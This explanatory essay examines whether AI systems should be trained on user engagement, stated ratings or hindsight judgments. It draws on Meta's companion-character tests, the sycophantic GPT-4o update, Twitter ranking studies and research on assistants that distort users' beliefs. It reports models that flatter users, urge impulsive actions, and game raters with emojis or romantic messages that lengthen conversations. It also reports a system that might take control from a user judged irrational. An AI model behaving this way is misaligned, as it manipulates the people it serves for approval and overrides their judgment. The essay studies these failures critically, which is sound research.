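People lose nothing by giving an inaccurate survey answer, and they often don't know why they choose as they do. The stated priorities of PRISM's participants barely predicted which features of an answer they rewarded, and most of Wu's participants didn't notice when a page labeled the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Someone who renews a subscription every month has had time to learn whether the product helps, and loses money if it doesn't. A developer who overrides such choices because users would supposedly want something else on reflection may be replacing their judgment with its own.

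These arguments work best for choices that are costly and repeated. A single click is about as cheap as a survey answer.

Training for engagement can increase it, as Meta found with its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions that Meta released after launch and compared with the previous version in seven-day randomized tests. Seven of the eight raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how much of the week the average user was active) and 19.4% in depth (how much the active users did).

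Users would probably endorse some of the changes along the way. Responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%.

The one version that failed shows the harm in predicting behavior badly. On users' conversations, the reward model preferred this version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than any successful version had. But with real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. This version had also started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

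If behavior is the right target, nearly every failure to predict it matters. An AI rater that gives high scores to headlines phrased as questions will train a model to write headlines that readers skip, and simulated customers who never give up will not reveal the faults that make real customers leave. The remedy is mainly technical. Developers can train raters and simulators on what people did, and check the results with real users. But Meta's tests did not measure whether the users were better off.

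### When more use means less benefit

Even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can harm them by treating use as evidence of benefit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

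Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a far-sighted self. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, and the user then continues automatically. Otherwise, the far-sighted self decides whether to stay. It still has something to gain from further items with probability *q* after each one. Until that interest runs out, an item is worth *v* on average. Every item also costs *W*, the value of what the user could have done instead. The averages for a visit are

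items viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra ones they viewed on impulse. The table shows four cases with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
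| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, visits grow from five items to eight, but the benefit rises in one row and falls by more than half in the other. A company that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the two cases. If it keeps making the content harder to stop, visits grow to ten items and bring no net benefit. Beyond that, the user foresees that a visit won't be worth it and quits, so engagement drops to zero.

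This problem can also arise without tempting content. When each item is less useful, users may need more of them and stay longer, as when a site offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant that spread a simple answer over ten messages would have the same effect.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users about their visits, but comparing long visits with short ones would mislead the company. In the third row, a visit of one item brings an average benefit of 1 and a visit of ten items about 2, because long visits are often ones where the user had more to gain. The survey would therefore find that people were happier with longer visits, even though the change that lengthened visits made people worse off. To detect the harm, the company would have to survey users of both versions in a randomized test and compare their answers.

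The model assumes that the far-sighted self's preferences are the person's real ones. Because that self decides whether to visit at all, the model also implies that some behavior reflects considered judgment. On this view, Meta's measure of breadth is a better indicator of benefit than its measure of depth, although habit can also bring people back.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking system gave people what they said they wanted. The system ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the system would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.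 For each tweet, the users said whether they wanted to see others like it, without knowing which list it came from.

Overall, users rated the tweets the system chose slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the recent list. The tweets the system chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17).

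Twitter's own experiments had found that the system made people spend more time on the site. Engagement and stated preference therefore conflicted for political tweets but weakly agreed for tweets in general. The conflict was modest. If ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet chosen by the system would be rated lower than a recent one about 55% of the time.

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative list from the ten tweets that each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's list. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking tweets by people's stated preferences could therefore show them less of what their opponents think. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one. This greatly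 reduced hostility toward opponents without showing people more from their own side, but it relied on the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad.

The alternative lists drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. The ratings were also quick survey answers, which may differ from what people would conclude after reflection.

### Assistants that people like

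On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

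OpenAI's GPT‑4o update looked good in most automated tests, and a small group of users liked it in an A/B test, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

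Better predictions of those users' reactions would not have prevented the mistake, because the ratings came from real users and an AI rater that predicted them perfectly would also have favored the update. But feedback after the full release helped reveal the problem within days, so the mistake was in which feedback OpenAI relied on and how heavily it weighted that feedback, rather than in using feedback at all.

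Experiments have found the same attraction to flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, but the answers made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

The evidence on longer use of AI companions and similar products is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used companions more at first tended to keep doing so, and that this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by a company that employs some of the authors. People who used Ash on more days and for more minutes were functioning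 better after four weeks, adjusting for how well they functioned at the start. The number of messages they sent made no difference.

Both associations were small, and neither study randomly assigned people to use the product more. One product may be better for its users than the other, but the users may also have differed to begin with. Randomizing the assistant's behavior would be a stronger method. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a way to do this by adjusting a model's internal activity so that it seeks a relationship with the user more or less strongly.

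Rewarding longer conversations risks encouraging romantic messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. A reward model trained to predict long conversations could learn to favor such messages even if they don't cause people to keep talking. Meta selected training examples partly by the predicted chance that a user would reply within ten minutes.

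### Ratings after the consequences

One way to get closer to considered judgment is to ask people for a rating once they know how things turned out. A rating given right after a conversation depends on what the person expects to happen, so an assistant can raise it by making them too optimistic. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues removes this incentive by simulating outcomes without using the assistant's claims about the products, though the simulation can still be wrong for other reasons.

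In the human test, 200 people used either an assistant trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome (hindsight ratings).

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
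| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

An AI rater that predicted people's first ratings perfectly would consider the two assistants about equally good.

This setting favored hindsight because the researchers told participants what they needed, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and buyers learned at once whether their product met the requirement. It may take years to learn whether advice about a career or a marriage was right, and people may never agree on what a good outcome would have been.

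If considered judgment is the right target, an AI rater's failure to predict whether someone will click or watch a sixth video may be harmless. The rater needs to predict what people will think once they know more, and few tests of language models measure that ability. Some failures to predict behavior still matter, because the outcome of advice depends on what people do with it. For example, a user may sincerely endorse an exercise plan and abandon it after a week. If the rater simulates the user following the plan for a year, it will rate the plan too highly.

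### Telling goals from mistakes

Hindsight helps only if people discover that something went wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

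Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of those who acted on such beliefs showed no regret. Ratings were well below average when users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then feeling that "it wasn't me". This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify such actions. They also had no ratings of alternative answers to the same users. Still, the results suggest that ratings can fail to reflect a harm the user doesn't recognize.

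Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is more general. They describe a person as a combination of goals and a planner, which turns the goals into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Even one who can predict every action perfectly can't tell which combination produced them, because very different combinations fit equally well:

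- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what they want.
- The person has no goals and would act this way regardless.

Someone who watched six videos may have wanted to watch six, wanted to do something else, or had no preference. Treating all behavior as a sign of what people want assumes the first explanation.

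Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Each of the three odd explanations needs little more than a description of the person's actions and a short rule. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's many biases and how strong each one is. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a realistic explanation gives another that is about as simple and predicts the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three odd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable way to measure simplicity. They argue, but don't prove, that the realistic one is more complex.

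Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Looking at how she reached her decision could show which motive she had, but only if the observer knows what each step in her thinking means. Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is another action, and the observer has to assume that she is honest and understands her own motives.

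Inferring goals therefore requires assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Developers already make them. When they use the Bradley-Terry formula, they assume that raters' mistakes are random, so that the answer people pick more often is the better one. This fails when many raters make the same mistake, such as preferring flattery. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the far-sighted self is right, and using hindsight ratings requires assuming that people judge better once they know the outcome. These two assumptions seem more reasonable, but behavior alone can't confirm them.

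People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Language models may have learned some of them from text, which would explain why, in the experiment by Liu, Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o inferred preferences much as people do. But an AI rater that shares people's assumptions may also share their tendency to overestimate how rational others are.

The alternative is to say directly what is good for people. Sharma and colleagues do this in part by asking whether a user's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgments and actions reflect their own values. A developer can often check a belief's accuracy without relying on the user's approval, but it is much harder to tell whether a judgment is really the user's own. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer to the assistant. Being too sure about people's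 mistakes is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system trying to serve an irrational person's goals could have reason to take control away from that person.

If training needs such an account, the most important failure is misunderstanding why people act as they do, which a model can do even if it predicts their actions perfectly. A model that overestimates how rational people are will mistake their errors for goals and help them repeat those errors, while one that underestimates it will dismiss choices they meant to make. Researchers could test for both problems by mixing cases where there is independent evidence of a mistake, such as a purchase that doesn't meet the buyer's own requirements, with cases where people stand by an unusual choice after learning all the relevant facts.
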